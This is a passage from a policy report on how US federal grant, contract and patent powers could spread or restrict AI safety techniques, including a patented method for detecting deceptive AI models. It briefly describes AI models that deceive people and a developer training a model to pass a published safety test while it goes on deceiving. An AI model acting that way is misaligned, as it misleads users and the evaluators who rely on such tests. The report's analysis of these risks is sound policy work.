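| Small-business research award | Restricted for at least 20 years from the award | Almost nobody outside government without the company's consent; after that, users with a government purpose |

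The agency must also have a copy of the code. Many research contracts require a report but not software, so the agency has broad rights in code it has never received. Some civilian contracts include a clause that lets the agency order such material for up to three years after it accepts the work. An official who expects to need the code should list it among the deliverables from the start.

#### Grants and contracts

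The university in Case A had a grant, so the agency's rights to its code depend on the term "federal purposes", which the rules don't define. The rules clearly let the agency give the code to a company that is monitoring the agency's own AI models. The agency might argue that making AI safer for the public is also a federal purpose, and give the code to every developer on that basis. The university could reply that this would turn a limited licence into an unlimited one, and the firm would still have its patent licence.

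Since 2024 the grant rules have stated that the agency can require researchers to place their work in a public repository. This makes the code public, but people who download it still need permission to reuse it. The agency should therefore ask for an open-source licence as well as a deposit.

Civilian contracts give an agency more freedom, except when the contractor claims copyright in software it writes under the contract. A contractor normally needs the agency's permission to do this, but universities often get it in advance through a special version of the clause. Once the contractor has claimed copyright, the agency can use and adapt the code and have others do so on its behalf, but it can't distribute the code to the public.

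In defence contracts, a "government purpose" includes asking another company to build on the code for the military, but not letting that company sell the result commercially. Small business awards are the least useful kind for an agency that wants to spread a safety tool. If a start-up writes the tool under such an award in 2027, the agency may have to wait until at least 2047 to give the code to a competing supplier.

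These rights do not give an agency the code of a commercial chatbot. When an agency buys one, it normally accepts much the same licence as other customers. In an "other transaction" agreement, such as the Defence Department's awards to frontier companies, the agency and the company negotiate the data rights. Agencies have been rewriting their purchasing rules since 2025, so an official should read the clause in the actual contract.

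#### The 2026 proposal on grants

In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed new rules for federal grants. They were still a proposal in December, according to McLean (2026), in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*. The most disputed change would have political appointees approve awards to make sure they match the administration's priorities.

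That change affects who gets a grant and doesn't address who may share the code afterwards. But the current copyright rule is in the regulations the office wants to rewrite, so an agency should check the final wording before relying on the rights described above. The approval process could also affect open-release terms indirectly, since an appointee who must approve an award could insist on such a term or ask the agency to remove it.

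### Case A: buying only monitored AI

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs decides to use the university's detection method on every AI system its staff use. The patent doesn't prevent this, because the government-use licence covers the department and its suppliers. The department can ask the funding agency for the university's code and pass it to those suppliers for this work. It can't give them the firm's own improvements, so each supplier has to write its own version or buy the firm's product.

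The department then makes the method a condition of its contracts. A July 2025 executive order set a precedent for terms of this general kind when it told agencies to put requirements on truthfulness and ideological neutrality into their contracts for large language models. The department would still have to justify naming one method, because federal purchasing rules discourage requirements that unnecessarily exclude suppliers. It could instead ask for a certain deception detection rate and say in the contract that suppliers may use the university's method to achieve it.

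One supplier sells the same AI model to the department, to private hospitals and to app developers. How far the method spreads through that company depends on how it works:

- If the method is a test that the company runs once on each new model, one test for the department tells the company whether the model deceives people. Private hospitals benefit from any repair the company makes, although they have no licence. The patent owner might object that the company ran the test for all its customers, so the company should run it on the version it delivers to the department and keep a record.
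- If the method is a monitor that checks every conversation, each one involves a new use of the patent. The licence covers the department's conversations but not those of a private hospital, even if the software is identical. The company would have to switch the monitor off for the hospital or pay the firm for a licence.

A monitoring requirement could still lead to wider use. Once the company has built the monitor for the department, offering it to hospitals too would cost little apart from the licence fee. The firm would then have a customer that knows the method works. But a company could confine the monitor to a separate government product. Anthropic and OpenAI have already offered separate versions of their models for government users.

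The requirement wouldn't apply to a developer that doesn't sell to the government, and it would have limited influence over one that earns only a small part of its income from federal contracts. Several agencies could have more effect by adopting the same requirement, because a supplier would be less likely to give up all of their business than one contract. They could also share test results so that suppliers wouldn't have to prove the same thing several times.

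### If the grant had required open code

If the funding agency had required the university to release its code under an open-source licence, developers wouldn't need a federal contract to get it. A start-up could download the monitor on the day the researchers published their paper and use it for any customer. Private hospitals would have the same access as the Department of Veterans Affairs.

The terms of the licence would matter, because permission to copy code doesn't always include permission to use a patent. The commonly used Apache 2.0 licence expressly grants rights to any patents owned by the contributors that their code would otherwise infringe. The shorter MIT licence doesn't mention patents, so a developer might have to argue in court that permission was implied. Even Apache 2.0 might not protect a developer that wrote its own version of the method instead of using the released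 code.

The agency can get the code through its data terms. If it also requires the university to license the patent to everyone, it limits the university's control over a subject invention, so it should make an exceptional circumstances determination before the award. A voluntary promise by the university would avoid that step, but the agency would have to get it before the university signed an exclusive licence.

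Openly releasing a safety test can make it less reliable. A developer could train its model to pass the published version while the model continued to deceive people in other ways, or a model might accidentally learn the test's examples from its training data. The researchers could release the code and keep some of the test examples private, perhaps with an independent evaluator. The agency should write this into the award, since nobody can make the examples secret again after the university has posted them.

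The firm would have little reason to pay for an exclusive licence for code that anyone could download. It could still sell a hosted service or technical support. If the method needed expensive further work before anyone could rely on it, the agency might have to pay for that work itself, or let the researchers delay the release while they looked for a partner.

In Case C, officials want to keep the training algorithm from rivals abroad. To do so, they would need to leave the standard open-release terms out of the award and make sure any review of the paper before publication also covers the code.

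## Whether a licence would change who uses the technique

All the powers covered so far change who has permission to use an invention. That matters only when the patent is what stops somebody from using it. In Case A, a developer without a licence may have ignored the university's detection method for other reasons. The test might be awkward to run, or the developer's customers might not care about the result. Marching in could then take the agency two years without changing who uses the method.

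### What exclusive rights do to later use

It is hard to measure how much a patent limits others' use of an invention, because owners tend to patent the inventions that look most valuable, which are also the ones other people most want to build on. Two economic studies found ways around this problem.

*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams 2012) draws its evidence from the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project posted its sequences online for anyone to use. Celera, a private company, published a draft genome in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. If Celera had sequenced a gene first, it controlled the data by contract. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay for it and negotiate a licence for any resulting product. These terms covered 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of the total, and everyone knew they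 would end by 2003, when the public project would have sequenced the same genes.

By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each of Celera's genes affects human traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test for about 3 per cent of Celera's genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, so Williams also followed the same genes before and after Celera lost control of them, and compared genes it had controlled for longer and shorter periods. She estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

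Surprisingly, a right that lasted two years at most left a gap that was still visible in 2009. Even a short exclusive licence could do lasting harm, because researchers who start work on something else may not come back. Williams cites a similar result for genetically engineered mice, where scientific citations rose by 20 to 40 per cent after DuPont's restrictions ended.

Celera's control came from a contract, not a patent. Williams did not try to determine whether the world would have been better off without Celera, whose arrival may have pushed the public project to move faster. The same uncertainty applies to Case A, where the firm's exclusive licence may be why a working version of the test exists.

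Galasso and Schankerman (2014), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, studied how losing a patent affects the number of later patents that cite it, across many fields. A computer program randomly picks three judges for each patent case at the Federal Circuit, and some judges are more likely than others to hold patents invalid. Whether an owner loses a patent therefore depends partly on which judges are picked, which is unrelated to the quality of the invention. The study used this randomness to estimate the effect of losing a patent. Applicants must still cite an invalidated patent when it is relevant, so the citation count remains meaningful after the owner's rights have gone.

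When a court invalidated a patent, later citations to it rose by about 50 per cent on average. The rise began only two years after the decision, which suggests that it came from new inventors entering the field rather than from publicity about the case. But invalidation had no measurable effect for most patents. The effect appeared in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. It came entirely from patents that large firms had owned, and small firms did most of the new work.

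This is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to use licences to spread an AI technique, since computing is one of the fields where patents were an obstacle. It is less encouraging for Case A, because the owner is a university, and if its licensee is a start-up, the case looks more like those in which removing the patent made no difference. Officials should worry more if a large AI developer holds the exclusive licence.

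Both studies measure whether people built something new, but officials want to know who would use the technique. A developer that runs a safety test on its own model writes no paper and cites no patent, so neither study would count that use. Patents that reach the Federal Circuit are also unusually valuable, so the 50 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of an ordinary patent.

### When a patent owner and a user can't agree

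Galasso and Schankerman use a simple model to show why an invention's owner and a potential user sometimes fail to agree on a price, even when the invention is worth more to the user than the owner would lose by sharing it.

Suppose a company wants to turn a patented method into a product. Development will cost $6 million, and the product will be worth either $10 million or $7 million. The company knows which, but the patent owner doesn't, and the owner can make only one offer. The company would accept a fee of $1 million in either case. It would accept a fee of $4 million only if the product is worth $10 million, and that fee would take all the profit. If the owner thinks the two values are equally likely, the higher fee earns $2 million on average, so the owner charges that, and half the time nobody develops the product.

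Without the patent, two companies could try to develop the product, but only one could win the rights to it. If both tried, both would lose money on average, so each would sometimes hold back in case the other went ahead. On these figures, at least one would develop the product about 72 per cent of the time, so the patent does harm. But if the owner thinks there is only a one-in-five chance of the higher value, it charges $1 million and the product is always developed, compared with 58 per cent of the time without a patent.

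The best argument for exclusivity in this model is that companies fear racing each other. That argument hardly applies to running a safety test, because ten developers can test their own models with the same method without making it less useful to one another. It applies more to a company that wants to build and sell a testing tool, which supports treating the two uses separately, as the model licence clause for Case A does.

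The pricing problem does apply. The owner can't easily tell how much a developer values a test, and a high fee would put off the developers who care least about safety.

Stanford avoided most of this problem with the Cohen-Boyer gene-splicing patents by offering companies a standard non-exclusive licence at a modest price. Hundreds of companies took one, and So and colleagues' figures on the resulting products show how widely the technique spread. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much faster it would have spread for free. The patents are good evidence that a modest fee need not stop people from using something they want. But companies expected to make a great deal of money from gene splicing, so the patents are weak evidence about techniques that few companies want.

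### Safety techniques that are already free

For AI, the most useful evidence comes from techniques that anyone may use for free. If developers don't use those either, the lack of a licence is probably not what keeps them from using techniques that require one.

Text watermarking is a close parallel, although it marks a model's writing rather than checking the model's behaviour. At each word, the model uses a secret key to slightly favour some of the acceptable choices. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured choices to judge whether the text came from that model. Google has used its version, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. That October, Mullins (2024) announced in *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* that developers could use it with any language model.

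Anthropic adopted a watermark based on SynthID-Text in August 2026, nearly two years after Google published the technique. European Union rules requiring AI companies to mark their output took effect on 2 August (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* presents the marking as part of the company's commitments under the EU's code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed. Anthropic might eventually have adopted a watermark without the law, but it seems very unlikely that the company was waiting for Google's permission.

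OpenAI had built its own watermark, so it didn't need anyone's permission to use it. The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT* reported in 2024 that the tool had been in development for more than a year but had not been released. In an internal report, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if it had a watermark. OpenAI also worried about wrongly flagging people's own writing and about the burden on people who write in a second language, according to Nemecek and colleagues.

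#### Real and imagined costs

OpenAI's concern about its users seems reasonable given how Claude users reacted to Anthropic's watermark. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and many complained that the watermark would make the model's code worse. A tool advertised as removing the mark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had shown that it worked.

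Nemecek and colleagues tested the complaint on two freely downloadable models, using the open-source version of SynthID-Text. They generated each model's answers to 500 prompts with and without the watermark. The watermark changed prose quality no more than rerunning the model with a different random starting point did. On 364 programming problems, one model solved 61.8 per cent with the watermark and 61.4 per cent without it, while the other solved 60.7 per cent with it and 63.8 per cent without.

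The measured downside was small, at least for these two models, but customers left because of the downside they expected. Free access to the method doesn't help a developer with that problem, but a law that applies to every company does, because it leaves customers fewer unmarked alternatives.

Image generators show a similar gap. Free tools for marking images had existed for years when *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used systems and found that 38 per cent had adequate watermarking and 8 per cent properly labelled deepfakes.

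Some safety techniques make models worse at other things, an effect called the safety tax or alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several studies in which safety training weakened a model's reasoning. The size of the loss seems to depend on the method. In one of the studies, training on shorter chains of reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, and other researchers tried freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

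Developers are more likely to adopt techniques that are simple to add and do little damage to a model's abilities, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). This is plausible, but it is the judgement of researchers who want people to use their method, not a measurement of adoption. The paper's method adds synthetic data to the ordinary training mix, so it needs no new algorithm. The method in Case A should do well by this standard if developers run it once on a finished model, because it leaves the model unchanged. A monitor that reads every conversation would make every answer cost more.

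#### Weak incentives and awkward tools

A free licence lowers the cost of a safety test but doesn't give an AI company any more reason to run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a typical market failure, in which the harm from an AI system often falls on people other than the company or its customers. The company then gains little by preventing that harm, and it may fall behind competitors that spend their time on development instead.

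Smaller companies have more practical difficulties. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University on open AI models, reports that a lack of standards makes safety measures slower and more expensive to put in place. Several tools do the same job, and many don't work together. This affects companies that build on open models most, because most commercial models come with some safety filters built in. A federal grant to maintain one good version of a test would probably help these companies more than a licence to the patent behind it.

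Secrecy is a separate obstacle to wider use. Outsiders can download SynthID-Text, but they can't see how strongly Google or Anthropic applies it, or whether either company turns it off for code. If a developer keeps a whole safety technique secret, a patent licence wouldn't give others the information they need to use it.

This evidence suggests that patents are a minor obstacle for most AI safety techniques, but it is biased. Researchers mostly study techniques that they and their colleagues have published freely, so the evidence would rarely include a patented technique that developers quietly avoided.

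#### Finding out in Case A

Before choosing which power to use, officials can look for direct evidence that a licence would change who uses the technique. The simplest is a written licence request that the university or the firm refused. Officials could also ask each developer whether it would run the test within three months if the patent disappeared, and which engineers would do the work. A company that wants the method should be able to answer both questions.

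Officials may also be able to compare use in different countries. If the university patented its method only in the United States, developers in Britain or Canada are already free to use it there. If none of them do, an American licence is unlikely to change much. If several do and American developers don't, the patent is probably the obstacle, and officials have a much better case for marching in.

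### How AI companies use patents

Large AI companies rarely use their patents to stop others from using a technique. Calvin and Leung quote a Google patent lawyer who in 2013 compared the industry's habit of collecting patents for deterrence to "mutually assured destruction". When Google spent $12 billion on the phone maker Motorola in 2011, analysts thought it mainly wanted the patents.

Some companies share their patents on the condition that users don't sue them over patents. Google does this with a pool of its patents. Facebook attached a similar term to React, its popular free software for building websites, so anyone who sued Facebook over patents lost the licence to its patents covering React. Facebook dropped the term in 2017 after developers objected.

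In 2024, OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively. The pledge doesn't cover anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) argues that the last exception could include competing with OpenAI or even criticising it. The firm also points out that OpenAI can change the pledge at any time and that the pledge might not bind a buyer of its patents.

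MBHB probably goes too far in treating the pledge as legally worthless, because American courts can stop a patent owner from suing someone who reasonably relied on a promise not to sue. But a company planning to spend heavily on one of OpenAI's methods would be wise to get a signed licence. MBHB is right that the pledge gave away little. It found only 11 American patents belonging to OpenAI at the time, while Microsoft received more than 1,800 in 2023. OpenAI protected its models mainly by keeping them secret.

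This makes a licence less useful in Case B, where competitors need to know how a privately funded training method works. Officials could try to buy that knowledge. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera in exchange for free access might have been better than letting it control the genes. An agency could make a similar offer for a training method, provided the purchase included an explanation that other engineers could follow.

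Universities are more likely than AI developers to enforce their patents. A university that sells no AI models has little to fear from a countersuit, and it may want the royalties. Rensselaer sued Amazon over a patent on answering questions in ordinary language, but lost. A developer that ignores a rival's patent might therefore take a university's more seriously, which is one reason Case A is the most promising of the three for march-in.

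### Licences that forbid certain uses

A patent owner can license a technique on condition that nobody uses it for certain purposes. The best-known example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds important patents on it, and the early ones disclose NIH funding. BioEdge's *Using patents to restrict harmful applications of CRISPR* describes two of the institute's licences.

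When the Broad licensed CRISPR to the agricultural company Monsanto, it barred Monsanto from making gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. It also barred the company from producing sterile seeds that would force farmers to buy new ones every year, and from doing research to commercialise tobacco products. An earlier licence to Editas Medicine ruled out editing human embryos, eggs and sperm, and altering animals to grow organs for human transplants.

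The argument for such conditions is that they can take effect quickly. The Broad didn't have to wait for Congress to legislate on gene drives, and it could set different limits for a seed company and a drug company. The ethicist Christi Guerrini and fellow academics urged other inventors to do the same, as a supplement to legislation and professional standards, not a replacement. The Bayh-Dole Act doesn't prevent a university from using such terms when it owns a subject invention. In Case C, a university could license its training algorithm only to companies that agreed to test every large model they trained with it and to keep the method from certain foreign buyers.

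#### Passing the conditions on

A single licence binds only the company that signs it. In 2023, Cason Schmit and two colleagues proposed in *Science* to extend the idea to AI by borrowing from free software and patent trolls, companies that buy patents to sue people.

The proposal borrows share-alike licences, also called copyleft, from free software. Anyone who distributes software built on a share-alike program must release it on the same terms. Under the proposal, a developer would release a model or dataset under a licence that banned unethical uses, and everyone who built on it would have to impose the same ban. All the developers would assign their right to enforce the licence to one trusted organisation. Like a patent troll, it would hold many rights and specialise in enforcing them, but it would act for the public. It could fine violators and treat companies that reported their own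 mistakes more leniently.

The enforcer is the most useful part of the proposal. A professor who releases a model has little time or money for lawsuits, and companies don't expect to be sued. An organisation that holds thousands of licences could afford lawyers and build a record of enforcement.

Vendrov and Kozak made a related proposal, modelled on the GPL, the best-known share-alike licence. They suggested that a committee of safety and policy experts, perhaps helped by an automated test, could judge whether users had broken the terms. Courts in several countries have made large companies comply with the GPL and pay damages, so share-alike terms can be enforceable.

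A reader objected that large companies avoid GPL software for this reason and write their own versions instead. Vendrov replied that the GPL threatens a company's whole business, because it can force the company to give away its code, while most safety terms would add only a small cost. He conceded that companies might balk at a term that let someone else rewrite the licence later.

That reply is fair, but copyright protects the code and not the idea, so a large company could still write its own version to avoid even a small inconvenience. A patent on the method would address this, at least in the United States, because someone who writes new code for a patented method still infringes the patent. The strongest version of the proposal would therefore cover patents as well as code.

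### Whether the conditions would hold

The Broad's licensees sell seeds and medicines, which regulators and competitors can examine. A company that trains an AI model on its own computers is much harder to monitor, because the finished model may not show which training method produced it and the company needn't tell anyone. A patent owner can obtain the company's records through a lawsuit, but only after giving the court enough facts to make infringement plausible.

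Several things can improve a patent owner's chances of detecting unauthorised use. Licences can require regular reports and give an outside auditor access. Engineers change jobs, and some report misconduct. Techniques used while a model is answering questions may be easier to spot than those used only in training. These measures would work best on companies that have signed a licence and mostly intend to honour it, and would do little about a company that secretly copies the method from the published patent.

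Foreign developers are a harder problem, because a patent applies only in the country that granted it. An owner could also file in the handful of countries where companies train the largest models. A foreign company that runs its model in an American data centre would need a licence for any patented method the model uses there. But neither the foreign patents nor the American licence requirement would have much effect on a Chinese company that trains and runs its models in China, the kind of company officials in Case C have in mind.

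Since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent owner that wins in court doesn't automatically get an order to stop the infringement. Among other things, it has to show that money would not make up for the harm. A university that has already licensed its method to twenty companies for a fee will find this difficult, because the fee suggests that money is enough. The court may then set a royalty and let the infringer carry on without the safety conditions that a licence would have imposed.

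An owner could strengthen its case for a ban by refusing to license the dangerous use to anyone at any price. It could then argue that it was protecting the public rather than its income, and that a ban would serve the public interest, which courts also have to consider. Judges might be receptive if the danger were concrete. But no ban could stop the United States government or its suppliers, because the government has its own licence to subject inventions and can use any other patent under section 1498. A university that wanted to keep its algorithm out of weapons would have to persuade the Defense Department.

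Research would also continue. Celera's exclusive rights over genes it had sequenced cut later work on them by 20 to 30 per cent. A reduction of that size is a serious loss when officials want a technique to spread, but it would be a rather weak barrier to people they want to stop. Galasso and Schankerman's results suggest that small firms would feel most of the effect. The companies that train the largest models would probably be the hardest to slow down.

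A restriction that only delays the spread of a technique might still be worth the effort if it gave officials an extra year to prepare for cheaper AI training. Unlike a secrecy order, a patent also binds people in the country who discover the same method independently. But patenting a method makes it public, and enforcing the patent can be slow. Arbutus and Moderna took four years to settle their dispute.

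Conditions on use are most likely to hold when the licensee needs something from the licensor besides permission. If the university in Case A kept supplying new test questions as models improved, it could stop sending them to a company that broke the rules, without having to detect infringement from outside or persuade a judge to order a ban. The same approach could work in Case C if the contractor supplied tested software and support along with the algorithm, although a well-funded rival could probably manage without either.

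### Matching the aim to the power

| Aim | Power most likely to work | Main way it fails | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a future safety test available to all developers | A determination with a sharing clause or a patent bar, plus a requirement to release the code | Developers have no reason to run the test | Six months after release, nobody outside the project has run it |
| Open up a funded test that one firm holds exclusively (Case A) | March-in, mainly as a threat that brings the university and firm to negotiate | The method goes out of date before the procedure ends | No developer will say when it would start using the test |
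| Get a funded safety technique into the government's own AI systems | The government-use licence, written into purchasing contracts | Suppliers confine the technique to a separate government product | Bids price it as an extra for government customers only |
| Use a privately funded method in government work | Section 1498 | The patent leaves out the know-how needed to make the method work | Suppliers ask for the owner's engineers as well as permission |
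| Get competitors to adopt a privately funded method (Case B) | No power under the Act; the agency can offer to buy a licence and an explanation | The company values its lead more than the payment | It offers a patent licence but refuses to explain the method |
| Keep AI training that uses a funded method in the United States | A U.S. Manufacturing Plan that names where training will happen | Companies avoid the method, or train at home and sell the model abroad | Prospective licensees ask for waivers before they discuss price |
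| Keep a funded algorithm from rivals abroad (Case C) | Publication review agreed before the work starts, then a secrecy order if someone applies for a patent | Someone publishes it or discovers it independently | Other laboratories post papers on closely related methods |
| Allow a technique but forbid some uses | Conditions in the owner's licences, backed by audits and continuing support | Companies write their own version and nobody can tell | Few companies ask for a licence, yet similar features appear in their products |
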